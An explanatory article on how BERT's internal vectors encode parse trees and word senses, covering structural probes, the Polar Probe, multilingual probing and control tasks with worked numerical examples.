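# How BERT's internal vectors represent syntax and word meaning

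## Vectors, parse trees and word senses: the background

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. It reads a sentence and computes a vector for each word, which is a list of several hundred numbers that can be pictured as a point in a space of several hundred dimensions. The numbers depend on the whole sentence, so the same word has different vectors in different sentences. In 2019 John Hewitt and Christopher Manning at Stanford found that the distances between these points, after a suitable linear map, follow the grammar of the sentence. The same year, Coenen, Reif and colleagues reported in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* that the points also fall into groups by meaning. Understanding both findings requires some background on the network, some geometry, and what linguists mean by a parse tree and a word sense.

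### From a sentence to vectors

BERT first cuts the text into word pieces. It has about 30,000 of them, and it spells out a word that has no entry of its own with several fragments, so that "flightless" becomes "flight" plus "less". Google first developed the technique to segment Japanese and Korean for its speech recognition system, and later adopted it for translation. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) gives the example of "feud", which falls into "fe" and "ud", so the fragments need not mean anything. (A word in several pieces has several vectors, and anyone who wants one per word has to choose.)

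Each piece then receives a starting vector. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) built it by adding three vectors: one for the piece itself, one for its position in the sequence, and one for whether it belongs to the first or second passage, since BERT's input often contains two. Without the position vector, the network could not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

The word vectors then pass through BERT's layers. BERT is a transformer, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for translation. Each layer updates every vector in two steps. The first step, attention, moves information between words. For each word i, the layer computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, which are shorter vectors derived from the word's current one. The match between words i and j is the dot product qᵢ·kⱼ (multiply the entries pairwise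 and add up), divided by a constant that keeps the numbers moderate. The softmax function turns these matches into positive weights aᵢⱼ that sum to 1 over j, and the output for word i is the weighted sum Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ. Each layer runs several of these calculations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own learned queries, keys and values. In the second step, a small network processes each word's vector separately. Each step adds its result to the vector it received and then rescales the sum, so a word's vector at layer 9 is a modified version of its vector at layer 8.

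BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 heads each, vectors of 768 numbers, and 110 million parameters. BERT-large has 24 layers with 16 heads each, vectors of 1,024 numbers, and 340 million parameters.

Devlin and colleagues trained both on a fill-in-the-blank task. The training program picks 15% of the pieces at random, and BERT has to predict each original piece from the final-layer vector at that place. A blank symbol replaces the piece in 80% of the picked places, a random piece replaces it in 10%, and the original stays in the other 10%. In their example, "my dog is hairy" with "hairy" picked, the input might show a blank, "apple", or "hairy" in that place. Because BERT can't tell from the input which visible words it will have to predict, training pushes the network to keep a useful, context-dependent vector everywhere, not only at the blanks. In a second task, trained at the same time, BERT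 judged whether the second passage followed the first in the source text, as it did half the time.

The training text was 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. It was not labeled with parse trees or dictionary senses, so any information about them in BERT's vectors came from these two tasks.

BERT is now an old and very small model, but it remains the reference case, partly because Google published the weights and the experiments fit on a laptop (Coenen and colleagues ran theirs on MacBooks). BERT's attention also runs in both directions, so a word's vector can draw on the whole sentence. Since a parse tree spans the whole sentence, this makes BERT a better place to look for one than a left-to-right model such as GPT, in which a word's vector can draw only on the words before it. Most of the 2019 results that later studies confirm or dispute are also about BERT.

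### One word, many vectors

Older systems used one fixed vector per word. The best known is word2vec, which Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues trained to predict which words occur near a given word (*Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, 2013). Subtracting the vector for "Spain" from the vector for "Madrid" and adding the vector for "France" gives a vector whose nearest word is "Paris". But word2vec has only one vector for "bark", which has to represent both the sound a dog makes and the covering of a tree. In *Language, Context, and Geometry in Neural Networks*, a set of plain-language notes on their paper, Coenen, Reif and colleagues describe such a vector as a kind of "average" meaning.

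In "The bark of the oak was rough" and "The bark of the dog was loud", "bark" is the second word, so BERT gives it the same starting vector in both sentences. In the first layer, attention can mix information from "oak" into one copy and from "dog" into the other, which makes the two vectors differ. Each later layer draws on the vectors of surrounding words, which by then also contain some context. Coenen and colleagues use the term "context embedding" for the vector of a word in a particular sentence at a particular layer.

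A word's position in the sentence also shifts its vector. For words with one main sense, such as "happy", Coenen and colleagues plotted the first-layer vectors from many sentences in two dimensions and found a spiral ordered by that position.

### Distance, angle and subspace

Three dimensions are enough to define the geometry. Take three invented vectors:

u = (1, 2, 2), v = (1, 2, −2), w = (1, −2, 2)

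The distance between two vectors is the length of their difference. Here u − v = (0, 0, 4) and u − w = (0, 4, 0), so u is at distance 4 from both v and w. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angle) to −1 (opposite directions). All three vectors have length √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3, and u·v = 1 + 4 − 4 = 1, so the cosine similarity of u and v is 1/9, or about 0.11. It is the same for u and w, so u is equally close to v and w by either measure.

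A linear map makes each entry of the new vector a fixed weighted sum of the old entries. It can rotate, stretch or flatten a space but not bend it. For example, (x, y, z) → (x, y, 0) drops every point straight down onto the floor. The floor is a subspace, a flat set of points that includes the origin, and a map that drops points straight onto a subspace is called a projection. This projection has rank 2, meaning that two independent directions survive. It sends u and v to the same spot, with w 4 away. The projection onto the vertical axis, (x, y, z) → (0, 0, z), has rank 1 and sends u and w to the same spot, with v 4 away. Which points are grouped together therefore depends on the subspace.

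The floor and the vertical axis are orthogonal, meaning that every direction in one is at right angles to every direction in the other, so the dot product of (a, b, 0) and (0, 0, c) is always zero. By the Pythagorean theorem, the squared distance between two points is therefore their squared distance along the floor plus their squared distance along the axis. For v and w, this is 16 + 16 = 32. Moving a point up or down doesn't change its position on the floor. In BERT-base the space has 768 dimensions, and there is no reason to expect an interesting subspace to line up with the coordinates, so researchers have to find it by fitting a map to data.

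Cosine similarity between BERT vectors is hard to interpret without a baseline. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found that the vectors of all words lie in a narrow cone, so even randomly chosen words have similar vectors. If random pairs had an average cosine of 0.99, a cosine of 0.95 between two uses of "dog" would mean that those uses were less alike than an average random pair. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the random-pair average for each layer. With that correction, uses of the same word in BERT grow less alike towards the upper layers, and the best single fixed vector accounts for less than 5% of the variance in a word's context embeddings. Words like "the" and "of" vary among the most, although they are not usually thought to have many meanings. Ethayarajh concluded that BERT does not simply assign each use of a word one of a short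 list of sense vectors.

### Parse trees

In a dependency tree, every word except one hangs from the word it depends on. The exception is the root, usually the main verb. Take "The dog near the tree barked". The root is "barked", and its subject "dog" hangs from it. "The" and "near" hang from "dog", "tree" hangs from "near", and the second "the" hangs from "tree". The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path that joins them:

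| | The | dog | near | the | tree | barked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| **dog** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **near** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **the** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| **tree** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| **barked** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

In the parse tree, "barked" is one step from "dog", although three words separate them in the sentence, and three steps from "tree", the word next to it. Going by word order alone, a reader would take "tree" as the subject of "barked". Stanford NLP's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt's account of his work with Manning, gives a similar example. "The chef who ran to the store was out of food" contains the string "the store was out of food", but it was the chef who was out of food. A model predicting plausible text after that sentence would do better if it connected "was" with "chef".

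Hewitt and Manning can compare trees with vector spaces because both have distances. The table above is also enough to recover every link in the tree, because two words are linked exactly when the distance between them is 1. It doesn't show which of two linked words depends on the other.

These distances depend on the annotation scheme. Some grammarians would attach "tree" directly to "dog" and put "near" below "tree", which makes the distance between "tree" and "barked" 2. Both 2019 studies took their trees from the Penn Treebank, a corpus of sentences that people had parsed by hand, so any claim that BERT's vectors match the tree refers to the tree under one convention.

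### Word senses, WordNet and SemCor

A word sense is one of the distinct meanings that a dictionary lists for a word. In this field the dictionary is usually WordNet, a database from Princeton, which represents each sense by a set of synonyms. For example, "board" and "plank" represent the piece of timber, while "board" and "committee" represent the group of people. Miller (1995), in *WordNet*, counted more than 118,000 word forms and 90,000 senses, with about 17% of the words having more than one sense. "Bark" has nine, four as a noun and five as a verb. The noun senses are the covering of a tree, a kind of sailing ship, the sound a dog makes, and a noise resembling the sound a dog makes. Lexicographers decide whether senses as close as the last two get separate entries, and a test that scores a model against WordNet depends on those decisions.

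Studying word senses in context also requires sentences whose words are labeled with their senses. Miller, Leacock and colleagues describe the making of one such corpus, now known as SemCor, in *A Semantic Concordance*. Annotators went through text from the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English assembled in 1963–64, and picked a WordNet sense for each noun, verb, adjective and adverb. For "horse" in "The horse and men were saved, but the oxen drowned", the software offered them the animal, a sawhorse, a chess piece, a gymnastic apparatus and heroin.

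SemCor became the main training corpus for programs that identify word senses. In *Word Sense Disambiguation*, Raganato, Camacho-Collados and Navigli (2017) put it into a standard format and knew of no larger corpus labelled by hand with WordNet senses. Their version has 226,036 sense labels, covering 33,362 different senses in 352 documents. A program must choose among 6.8 candidate senses, on average, for each labelled word.

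### What a probe can establish

Researchers can use labelled parse trees and word senses to test whether BERT's vectors contain this information. They usually use a probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen property from the vectors while BERT's own weights stay fixed. To probe for parts of speech, for example, they run labelled sentences through BERT, train a simple classifier on the context embeddings, and test it on sentences not used in training.

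If a probe succeeds, the vectors contain the information in a form that this kind of probe can extract. Stanford NLP acknowledges that this answers only a "proxy question", because it shows whether a linear map, or another type of probe, can recover grammar from the vectors, rather than whether the model has learned grammar. Failure is ambiguous too, since a linear probe will miss information that the vectors hold in a more complex form.

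Information can also be present in a vector without the network using it. If the rest of the network began by applying the map (x, y, z) → (x, y, 0) to u, v and w, the vertical coordinate would have no effect on its predictions, yet a probe that reads that coordinate would still separate v from the other two perfectly. To show that a network uses some piece of information, one has to alter that information and see whether the predictions change.

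### The puzzle of 2019

Hewitt and Manning's structural probe is a linear map fitted so that squared distances between the mapped context embeddings match the distances between words in the parse tree. It worked well enough that PAIR, a Google research group, wrote in a note on the result that language networks construct "geometric copies" of syntax trees. Coenen and colleagues then looked at the same kind of vectors and found that a word's vectors lie in different places depending on the sense in which it is used.

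The sentences "The bark of the oak was rough" and "The bark of the dog was loud" have the same parse tree, with the two "barks" from earlier at the same node. If a vector's position encoded only grammar, nothing would separate the two "barks", but if it encoded only meaning, we would have no reason to expect the distances between words in a sentence to follow the tree. Coenen and colleagues asked "how do all these different types of information coexist in a single vector?"

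Their paper, which also appears in conference proceedings as Reif, Yuan and colleagues (2019) because the author order changed, makes three claims. First, BERT's context embeddings separate word senses, and even shades of meaning within one sense. Second, syntax and meaning seem to lie in separate subspaces, much as the floor and the vertical axis held two different groupings of the same three points. Third, tree distance should match squared distance because ordinary distance cannot reproduce a branching tree exactly, while squared distance always can, given enough dimensions. The third claim includes a theorem, but the paper describes the second, which would resolve the puzzle, as a conjecture.

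## Linear maps that recover parse trees

The structural probe is a single matrix, B, that multiplies every context embedding. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) fitted one such matrix per layer and used it unchanged on every sentence. So if the distances between the transformed vectors match the parse tree in sentence after sentence, the match must come from BERT's vectors, which encode either the tree or some cue that usually accompanies it.

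### Fitting the probe

Write hᵢ for the context embedding of word i at the chosen layer, and average the pieces if the word has several. For BERT-base, B has k rows and 768 columns, so Bhᵢ is a list of k numbers. The probe's squared distance between words i and j is

d_B(i, j)² = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

This means subtracting one vector from the other, multiplying the difference by B, and summing the squares of the k entries in the result. B can stretch the directions that help predict the tree and flatten the ones that don't.

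Training needs sentences with known trees. If d_T(i, j) is the tree distance, the loss for a sentence of n words is

(1/n²) Σᵢⱼ | d_T(i, j) − d_B(i, j)² |

The loss for each sentence is the average error over all its word pairs. Dividing by n², where n is the number of words, stops long sentences from dominating the total loss because they have many more pairs. Gradient descent adjusts the linear map B to lower that total. Hewitt and Manning matched tree distance to squared distance because it worked better in practice than plain distance, and Coenen and colleagues later gave a mathematical reason.

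The probe's tree is the minimum spanning tree of the fitted distances, the set of links that joins all the words with the smallest total distance. A spanning tree is needed because the fitted distances are decimals like 1.3 or 2.6, so linked words aren't exactly 1 apart. The procedure starts with the shortest link and keeps adding the next shortest, skipping any that would close a loop, until every word is connected. The UUAS (undirected unlabelled attachment score) is the share of the true tree's links that appear in the probe's tree, ignoring punctuation.

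### A three-word example

In "Dogs chase cats", both nouns hang from "chase", so the tree distances are 1, 1 and 2. Suppose the context embeddings had only three entries:

dogs = (1, 0, 2), chase = (0, 0, 5), cats = (0, 1, 2)

The third entry is 2 for the nouns and 5 for the verb, so it might encode part of speech. Let B keep the first two entries and multiply the third by a number t.

| Pair | Tree distance | Squared distance, t = 1 | Squared distance, any t | Squared distance, t = 0 |
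|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs–chase | 1 | 10 | 1 + 9t² | 1 |
| chase–cats | 1 | 10 | 1 + 9t² | 1 |
| dogs–cats | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

At t = 1, B leaves the vectors unchanged, and the two nouns are the closest pair. The spanning tree therefore links them first, which is wrong, and then adds one of the two correct links, for a UUAS of 50%. The loss is 4t², so training shrinks t towards 0. At t = 0, B removes the part-of-speech entry and all three distances are exact.

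The spanning tree is already correct once t falls below 1/3, because 1 + 9t² is then less than 2. A probe can therefore achieve a perfect UUAS with inaccurate distances, as long as linked words are closer together than the alternative pairs. For that reason, Hewitt and Manning also reported how well the probe's distances rank all word pairs, including those far apart in the tree.

### Finding the root

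To recover the direction of each link, Hewitt and Manning fitted a second matrix, the depth probe, so that the squared length ‖Bhᵢ‖² matches the number of links between word i and the root. The word with the smallest value is the predicted root, and in any linked pair the deeper word is the dependent. In the example, t = 0 also happens to give the right depths, because "chase" has squared length 0 and the nouns have squared length 1.

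A layer could encode the distances between words in a parse tree without encoding their depths, because adding the same vector to every word's vector would change the vectors' lengths but not the distances between them.

### How much of the tree comes out

Hewitt and Manning tested both probes on held-out Penn Treebank sentences. Besides BERT, they used ELMo, a slightly older language model that is recurrent, meaning it processes words one after another. The correlations are rank correlations, where 1 is a perfect ordering.

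| Vectors | UUAS (%) | Distance correlation | Root found (%) | Depth correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right chain (no vectors) | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 | 0.27 |
| ELMo's context-free word vectors | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| The same, averaged with nearby words | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| The same, through a random recurrent network | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 | 0.75 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 | 0.87 |
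| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 | 0.87 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 | 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 | 0.89 |

The first four rows are baselines. Linking each word to the next gets 48.9% of the links right, because about half of English dependencies join neighbours. The random network is the same size as ELMo's but untrained, so its 59.8% shows how well a probe can do with word vectors that an arbitrary computation has mixed together. Its trees were mostly chains with a few simple deviations. The random network is the right baseline for BERT-large, which scores about 23 points higher, at 82.5%. That difference depends on what a network learned about combining words.

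Even without context, a linear map can often identify the root of a parse tree. It does so in 54.3% of sentences using ELMo's context-free vectors, presumably because verbs are recognisable in isolation. The figure for BERT-large is 90.1%.

Hewitt also tried the probe on a few sentences with more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The probe still placed the subject and verb close together, though Stanford NLP published these examples as an illustration, not a systematic test. The trees had errors elsewhere, such as "the" attached to a verb.

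BERT-base outscored larger and newer models in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026), which fitted structural probes with k = 64 to five models on the Penn Treebank. On the development sentences, BERT-base reached a UUAS of 81.5%, ahead of DeBERTa-v3 (78.8%), GPT-J (78.3%), GPT-2 (77.6%) and ModernBERT (76.2%). GPT-J has over fifty times as many parameters as BERT-base. Its score may be lower because it processes text only from left to right, but ModernBERT processes text in both directions and scored lowest.

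The same study tested a model pretrained on text with scrambled word order. Its best score was 9.3%, far below even the left-to-right chain. The treebank and probe were the same ones used for BERT, so they can't alone explain BERT's high scores.

Some links are much easier to recover than others. In BERT-base, the easiest were those in fixed expressions like "up to" and those between a passive verb and its auxiliary. Links to adverbial clauses, as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them", were among the hardest. As the distance between linked words grew, accuracy fell steeply over the first few words and then levelled off.

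### Sixty-four dimensions are enough

The scores in the first table come from a square B. Hewitt and Manning then limited the number of rows, k, which caps the rank of the map. UUAS rose with k until somewhere between 64 and 128 and then leveled off. ELMo, BERT-base and BERT-large all needed about the same number of rows, although BERT-base's vectors have fewer dimensions than the other two models'. Hewitt and Manning had no explanation for this.

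For BERT-large, 64 directions are about 6% of the 1,024 available. A parse tree that needs so few directions leaves plenty of room in the vector for other information, including word meaning. The remaining directions could still contain grammar, such as a second copy of the same information, which would not improve a probe that already had the first.

### Links of unequal length

If BERT's tree geometry were exact, every link would have squared length 1. Coenen and colleagues applied the probe to layer 16 of BERT-large and averaged the squared length for each type of link. The averages ranged from about 1.2, for types such as verb particles and adverbial clauses, to about 2.5, for fixed expressions and passive auxiliaries. They took these systematic differences as a sign that BERT's representation has a quantitative aspect that dependency grammar lacks.

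Oddly, fixed expressions and passive auxiliaries are also the links that Vigneaux and colleagues' probe recovered best, and adverbial clauses were among the worst. The comparison is loose because the models and layers differ, but it fits the three-word example, in which a long link stays in the spanning tree if the competing links are longer.

Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, tested a similar idea under tighter control. They fitted rank-64 probes to 13 left-to-right models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, then measured distances in questions such as these:

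- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

In the parse that Chen and Chin intended, "him" or "he" is one link away from "eat" or "ate" in all three questions, and an automatic parser kept this distance constant in 98.8% of their items. Yet the probe distance was longer in the second question than in the first, and shorter in the third, at a majority of layers in every model. The shifts were modest, roughly 5–20% of the baseline distance. The extra word "to" might explain the longer distance in the second question, but not the shorter one in the third, where the two words are adjacent, as they are in the first.

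Chen and Chin explain the pattern with phases, units in Chomsky's theory of grammar within which a sentence is built up piece by piece. On their account, "he" and "ate" are closer because they share a completed clause. That is one possible reading. The probe's training target contained no phases, so the distances do reflect something beyond the target, but "he ate" also differs from "him eat" in case and tense. (Chen and Chin argue against such surface explanations with an experiment that altered the models' internal vectors, though the predicted pair of opposite shifts appeared in only 8 of the 13 models.)

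### Reading links from attention

Besides context embeddings, attention seems a natural place to look for relations between words, because it assigns a weight to every ordered pair of them. For each pair, Coenen and colleagues collected the weight aᵢⱼ from every head in every layer of BERT-base. With 12 layers of 12 heads, this gives a list of 144 numbers, which they call the model-wide attention vector. They then trained two linear classifiers on these vectors, again with trees from the Penn Treebank.

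The first classifier predicted whether a dependency links the two words, and it was right 85.8% of the time. Half of its examples were linked pairs, so guessing would score 50%. Linked pairs are much rarer in a real sentence. A 20-word sentence has 190 pairs of words, ignoring order, and only 19 of them are linked. If the classifier were equally accurate on linked and unlinked pairs, it would find about 16 of the 19 links but also report about 24 that don't exist. The 85.8% is therefore not comparable with a UUAS. Coenen and colleagues also gave no simple baseline, such as one based on how far apart the words are. That baseline would do better than guessing, because so many links join neighbouring words.

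The second classifier took pairs known to be linked and chose among 30 types of link. It was right 71.9% of the time. Always choosing the most common type in the test set would have scored about 12%, so the attention weights clearly carry information about type. The average hides a huge spread, however. Recall is the share of a type's links that the classifier labels correctly:

| Type of link | Example | Recall | Test cases |
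|---|---|---|---|
| Object of a preposition | near → tree | 0.97 | 17,146 |
| Determiner | dog → the | 0.95 | 15,322 |
| Subject | barked → dog | 0.83 | 14,084 |
| Direct object | chase → cats | 0.66 | 7,957 |
| Auxiliary verb | barked → had | 0.08 | 6,914 |
| Clause after a preposition | by → barking | 0.01 | 957 |

Rarity explains only some of the failures. The classifier missed 92% of auxiliaries, even though they were nearly as common as direct objects. It may have mislabelled them as a more common type with similar attention weights, since training a linear classifier for overall accuracy can favour the larger class.

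### One subspace for eleven languages

Google also released a multilingual BERT, trained on text in 104 languages and about the size of BERT-base. Nothing in its training required it to represent grammar in the same way for each language. *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (Chi, Hewitt and Manning, 2020) used structural probes in 11 languages to examine whether it did. The parse trees followed Universal Dependencies, an annotation scheme that applies one set of relations to many languages.

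Probes trained and tested in the same language worked about as well as they had for English BERT. The best layers were again the 7th and 8th, and scores again stopped rising at a rank of about 64 to 128. Chi and colleagues then trained a probe on ten languages and tested it on the eleventh. They compared the result with the better of two baselines, a left-to-right chain and a multilingual BERT with random weights in its attention layers.

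| Test language | Baseline UUAS | Probe trained on the other ten | Probe trained on the test language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 57.1 | 70.4 | 72.8 |
| English | 57.4 | 68.9 | 80.1 |
| Finnish | 54.9 | 70.7 | 76.3 |
| Chinese | 44.2 | 51.3 | 66.3 |
| Average of all 11 | 54.9 | 70.4 | 76.8 |

On average, the probe trained on other languages achieved about 70% of the improvement over the baseline that a probe trained on the target language did. It lost almost none of that improvement for Arabic but two thirds of it for Chinese. So the languages share a good part of the subspace but not all of it. Part of the sharing might come from word pieces that several languages have in common. Chi and colleagues couldn't rule this out for every pair, though they saw some transfer even between languages that share very few word pieces.

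Principal angles also compare the subspaces directly, by measuring how far apart their best-matching directions are. Language pairs with smaller angles tended to transfer better, with an average rank correlation of 0.78.

A more specific test used French adjectives, which can come before or after the noun. Chi and colleagues took probes trained on languages that nearly always put the adjective first, such as English and German, and tested them on French. The probes recovered 84% of the links where the adjective came before the noun and 86% where it came after, as in "applications domestiques". A probe that had only learned to attach an adjective to the word on its right would have failed when the adjective came after the noun.

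The structural probe is never given the types of the links, but Chi and colleagues found them in its subspace. For each link they computed the difference vector B(h_head − h_dependent), then plotted the results with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points to two dimensions while trying to keep near neighbours together. The points formed clusters that mostly agreed with the official types, and French links fell into the same clusters as English ones. Some clusters were finer than the official types. For example, definite and indefinite articles formed separate clusters, but so did articles at the start of a sentence, which looks more like an effect of position than of grammar. With the randomly initialised model, the clusters mostly formed around individual words like "for" and "pour".

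t-SNE plots can exaggerate clusters, and Chi and colleagues made no numerical comparison with the official types. When they plotted the same vectors with principal component analysis, which is a plain linear projection, no clear pattern appeared.

### Angle for the type and direction of a link

A parse needs types and directions. In "Dogs chase cats" and "Cats chase dogs", the same two links join the same words, so a probe that reads only distances gives the same tree for both. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, proposed that the missing information lies in the direction of the difference vectors. Their Polar Probe is again a single matrix B, but it has to satisfy two objectives at once:

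L = L_S + λ L_A, with λ = 10

L_S is the structural probe's loss. L_A, the angular loss, uses only linked words. For each link e, let v_e = B(h_head − h_dependent). Then L_A is the average, over pairs of links e and e′ from anywhere in the corpus, of

(cos(v_e, v_e′) − s)²

where s is 1 if the two links have the same type and 0 if they don't. The loss is lowest when links of the same type point the same way and links of different types are at right angles. (The 2024 formula left the orientation of each link implicit. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, wrote it out as above, in slightly different notation.)

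The three-word example already meets both objectives. After mapping with t = 0, "dogs" is at (1, 0), "chase" at (0, 0) and "cats" at (0, 1). Head minus dependent is (−1, 0) for the subject and (0, −1) for the object, and these two vectors are at right angles. In "Cats chase dogs" the two nouns would swap places. All three distances between words would stay the same, but "chase" minus "cats" would now be (−1, 0), the subject direction.

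To label a new link, the probe compares the link's difference vector with the average vector for each type and picks the type whose cosine has the largest absolute value. The sign of that cosine gives the link's direction. For example, subtracting "chase" from "dogs" gives (1, 0), whose cosine with the subject average (−1, 0) is −1. The absolute value of 1 identifies a subject link, and the minus sign means that the second word, "chase", is the head.

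The two objectives can't always be met exactly, so the best B is a compromise between them. In "big old dog", both adjectives depend on "dog" through the same type of link. The angular objective requires both links to point the same way, and the distance objective requires both to have length 1. Meeting both requirements would put the two adjectives at the same point, although their tree distance is 2.

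Diego-Simón and colleagues trained the Polar Probe on the English Web Treebank, a collection of hand-parsed sentences from sources such as blogs and reviews. They used layer 16 of BERT-large and of two left-to-right models with 7 billion parameters, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. To test the angles, they measured how often two links of the same type have a higher cosine than two links of different types. This happened 95% of the time for the Polar Probe, 80% for the raw vectors, and 74% for the structural probe. A Polar Probe on a randomly initialised model scored 50%, the same as guessing, so the probe can't create the alignment by itself.

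The labelled attachment score, the stricter test, is the share of links whose existence, direction and type are all correct. BERT-large reached 70.2%, Llama-2-7B 62.9% and Mistral-7B 60.6%. Llama-2-7B's score was nearly double what the structural probe achieved on that model, while the UUAS stayed about the same, so the added objective did not make the distances less accurate. The best results came with 128 dimensions, near the upper end of the range that Hewitt and Manning found for distances alone.

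The structural probe's 74% is probably compatible with the clusters that Chi and colleagues saw in its subspace, though the two results seem at odds. Links of one type can be near neighbours, which t-SNE shows, without all pointing in the same direction, which the cosine measures. Principal component analysis showed no pattern, which fits this explanation. If it is right, a map fitted to distances keeps a good deal of information about link type but does not arrange it by angle, and the Polar Probe's right angles depend on a training objective that rewards them.

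The Polar Probe still makes mistakes on long and deeply nested sentences. In the 2025 tests, its accuracy on subject–verb links fell as adverbs moved the two words further apart, though more slowly than the structural probe's.

### How the tree builds up across layers

All these probes read one layer at a time. In *Derivational Probing*, Someya, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) studied the order in which the parts of a tree become readable. For each layer ℓ, they fitted a structural probe to a learned weighted average of a word's vectors from the bottom of the network up to ℓ. They then scored the links from the main verb to its direct dependents separately from the links inside smaller phrases such as the subject.

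They summarised each part by its expected layer, which weights every layer by how much it improves the score. If S(ℓ) is the UUAS at layer ℓ, the expected layer is

Σ ℓ · (S(ℓ) − S(ℓ−1)) / Σ (S(ℓ) − S(ℓ−1))

For example, if a score rises from 40% at the bottom to 60% at layer 1 and 70% at layer 2, the gains are 20 and 10 percentage points, and the expected layer is (1 × 20 + 2 × 10) / 30, or about 1.3.

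The test used 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia, with trees from an automatic parser. In both BERT-base and BERT-large, the links around the main verb had the highest expected layer in all four sentence patterns tested. In a sentence like "The concert caused a major stir", the links from "the" to "concert" and from "major" to "stir" appear in earlier layers of BERT than the links from the two nouns to "caused". In GPT-2, both kinds of link emerged at about the same depth.

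Someya and colleagues describe BERT's pattern as bottom-up construction, though the distance between words may account for much of it. Words inside a phrase tend to be close together, while a verb can be some way from the head of its subject. Vigneaux and colleagues found that BERT's deeper layers are better at recovering links between distant words. BERT might therefore recover short links before long ones, and the bottom-up order might be a result of this.

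Someya and colleagues also looked for a connection with BERT's behaviour. They gave it 1,000 pairs of sentences, such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" and the same sentence with "avoids", and checked whether it assigned the higher probability to the correct one. The links around the main verb emerged earlier in BERT-base's failures than in its successes, but later in BERT-large's failures than in its successes. Someya and colleagues suggest that there is a best time to assemble the main structure. But the evidence for this is thin, because BERT-base failed on only 16 pairs and BERT-large on 17, and the effect ran in opposite directions in the two models.

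## Does the probe find syntax or something correlated with it?

The structural probe learns its linear map from thousands of hand-parsed sentences, so some of its success may come from that training rather than from BERT. The probe could memorise how particular words tend to attach, or it could use cues that usually accompany grammar, such as which words make sense together ("dog" and "barked") or which words are adjacent. Any of these would give good trees on ordinary text, even if BERT's vectors did not represent syntax.

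### Memorising word by word

If BERT's vectors preserve the whole sentence, a powerful enough probe could learn to parse from them, much as a parser learns from text, and its success would reveal little about BERT. In the blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt compares this to training an image classifier on a camera's pictures. The pictures contain enough information to train the classifier, but nobody says that the camera has learned to classify images.

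In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. A control task has the same inputs and possible answers as the real task, but each word in the vocabulary has a randomly chosen answer. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each vocabulary word one of 45 tags at random, so "dog" might get the adverb tag and keep it in every sentence. A language model can't have learned these tags in advance, so a probe that gets them right on new sentences must have memorised them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

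For dependencies, the real task is to identify the word that each word grammatically depends on. The control task randomly assigns each vocabulary word one of three rules: attach it to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. Suppose "the" is assigned the last-word rule and "dog" is assigned the itself rule. In "The dog near the tree barked", the correct answer is then "barked" for both occurrences of "the", and "dog" for "dog".

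Hewitt and Liang tested several probes on the first layer of ELMo:

| Task | Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | Network with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Dependencies | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependencies | Bilinear, inputs randomly blanked in training | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
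| Dependencies | Network with one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The small network beats the bilinear probe by 3.3 points at predicting dependencies, but its lead is even larger at predicting random answers. Its extra accuracy on dependencies may therefore come from memorisation.

Hewitt and Liang did not test the structural probe. Its closest relative in the table is the bilinear probe, which scores a pair of words by hᵢᵀAhⱼ, with A a fitted matrix. The structural probe's squared distance contains a term of the same form. With M = BᵀB,

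‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² = hᵢᵀMhᵢ + hⱼᵀMhⱼ − 2hᵢᵀMhⱼ

The structural probe can presumably memorise something too, but a word's identity alone helps it very little. On ELMo's context-free vectors it recovered only 26.8% of links, against 82.5% for BERT-large. Memorising how individual words usually behave therefore can't explain the original result unless the vectors also encode which words surround each one.

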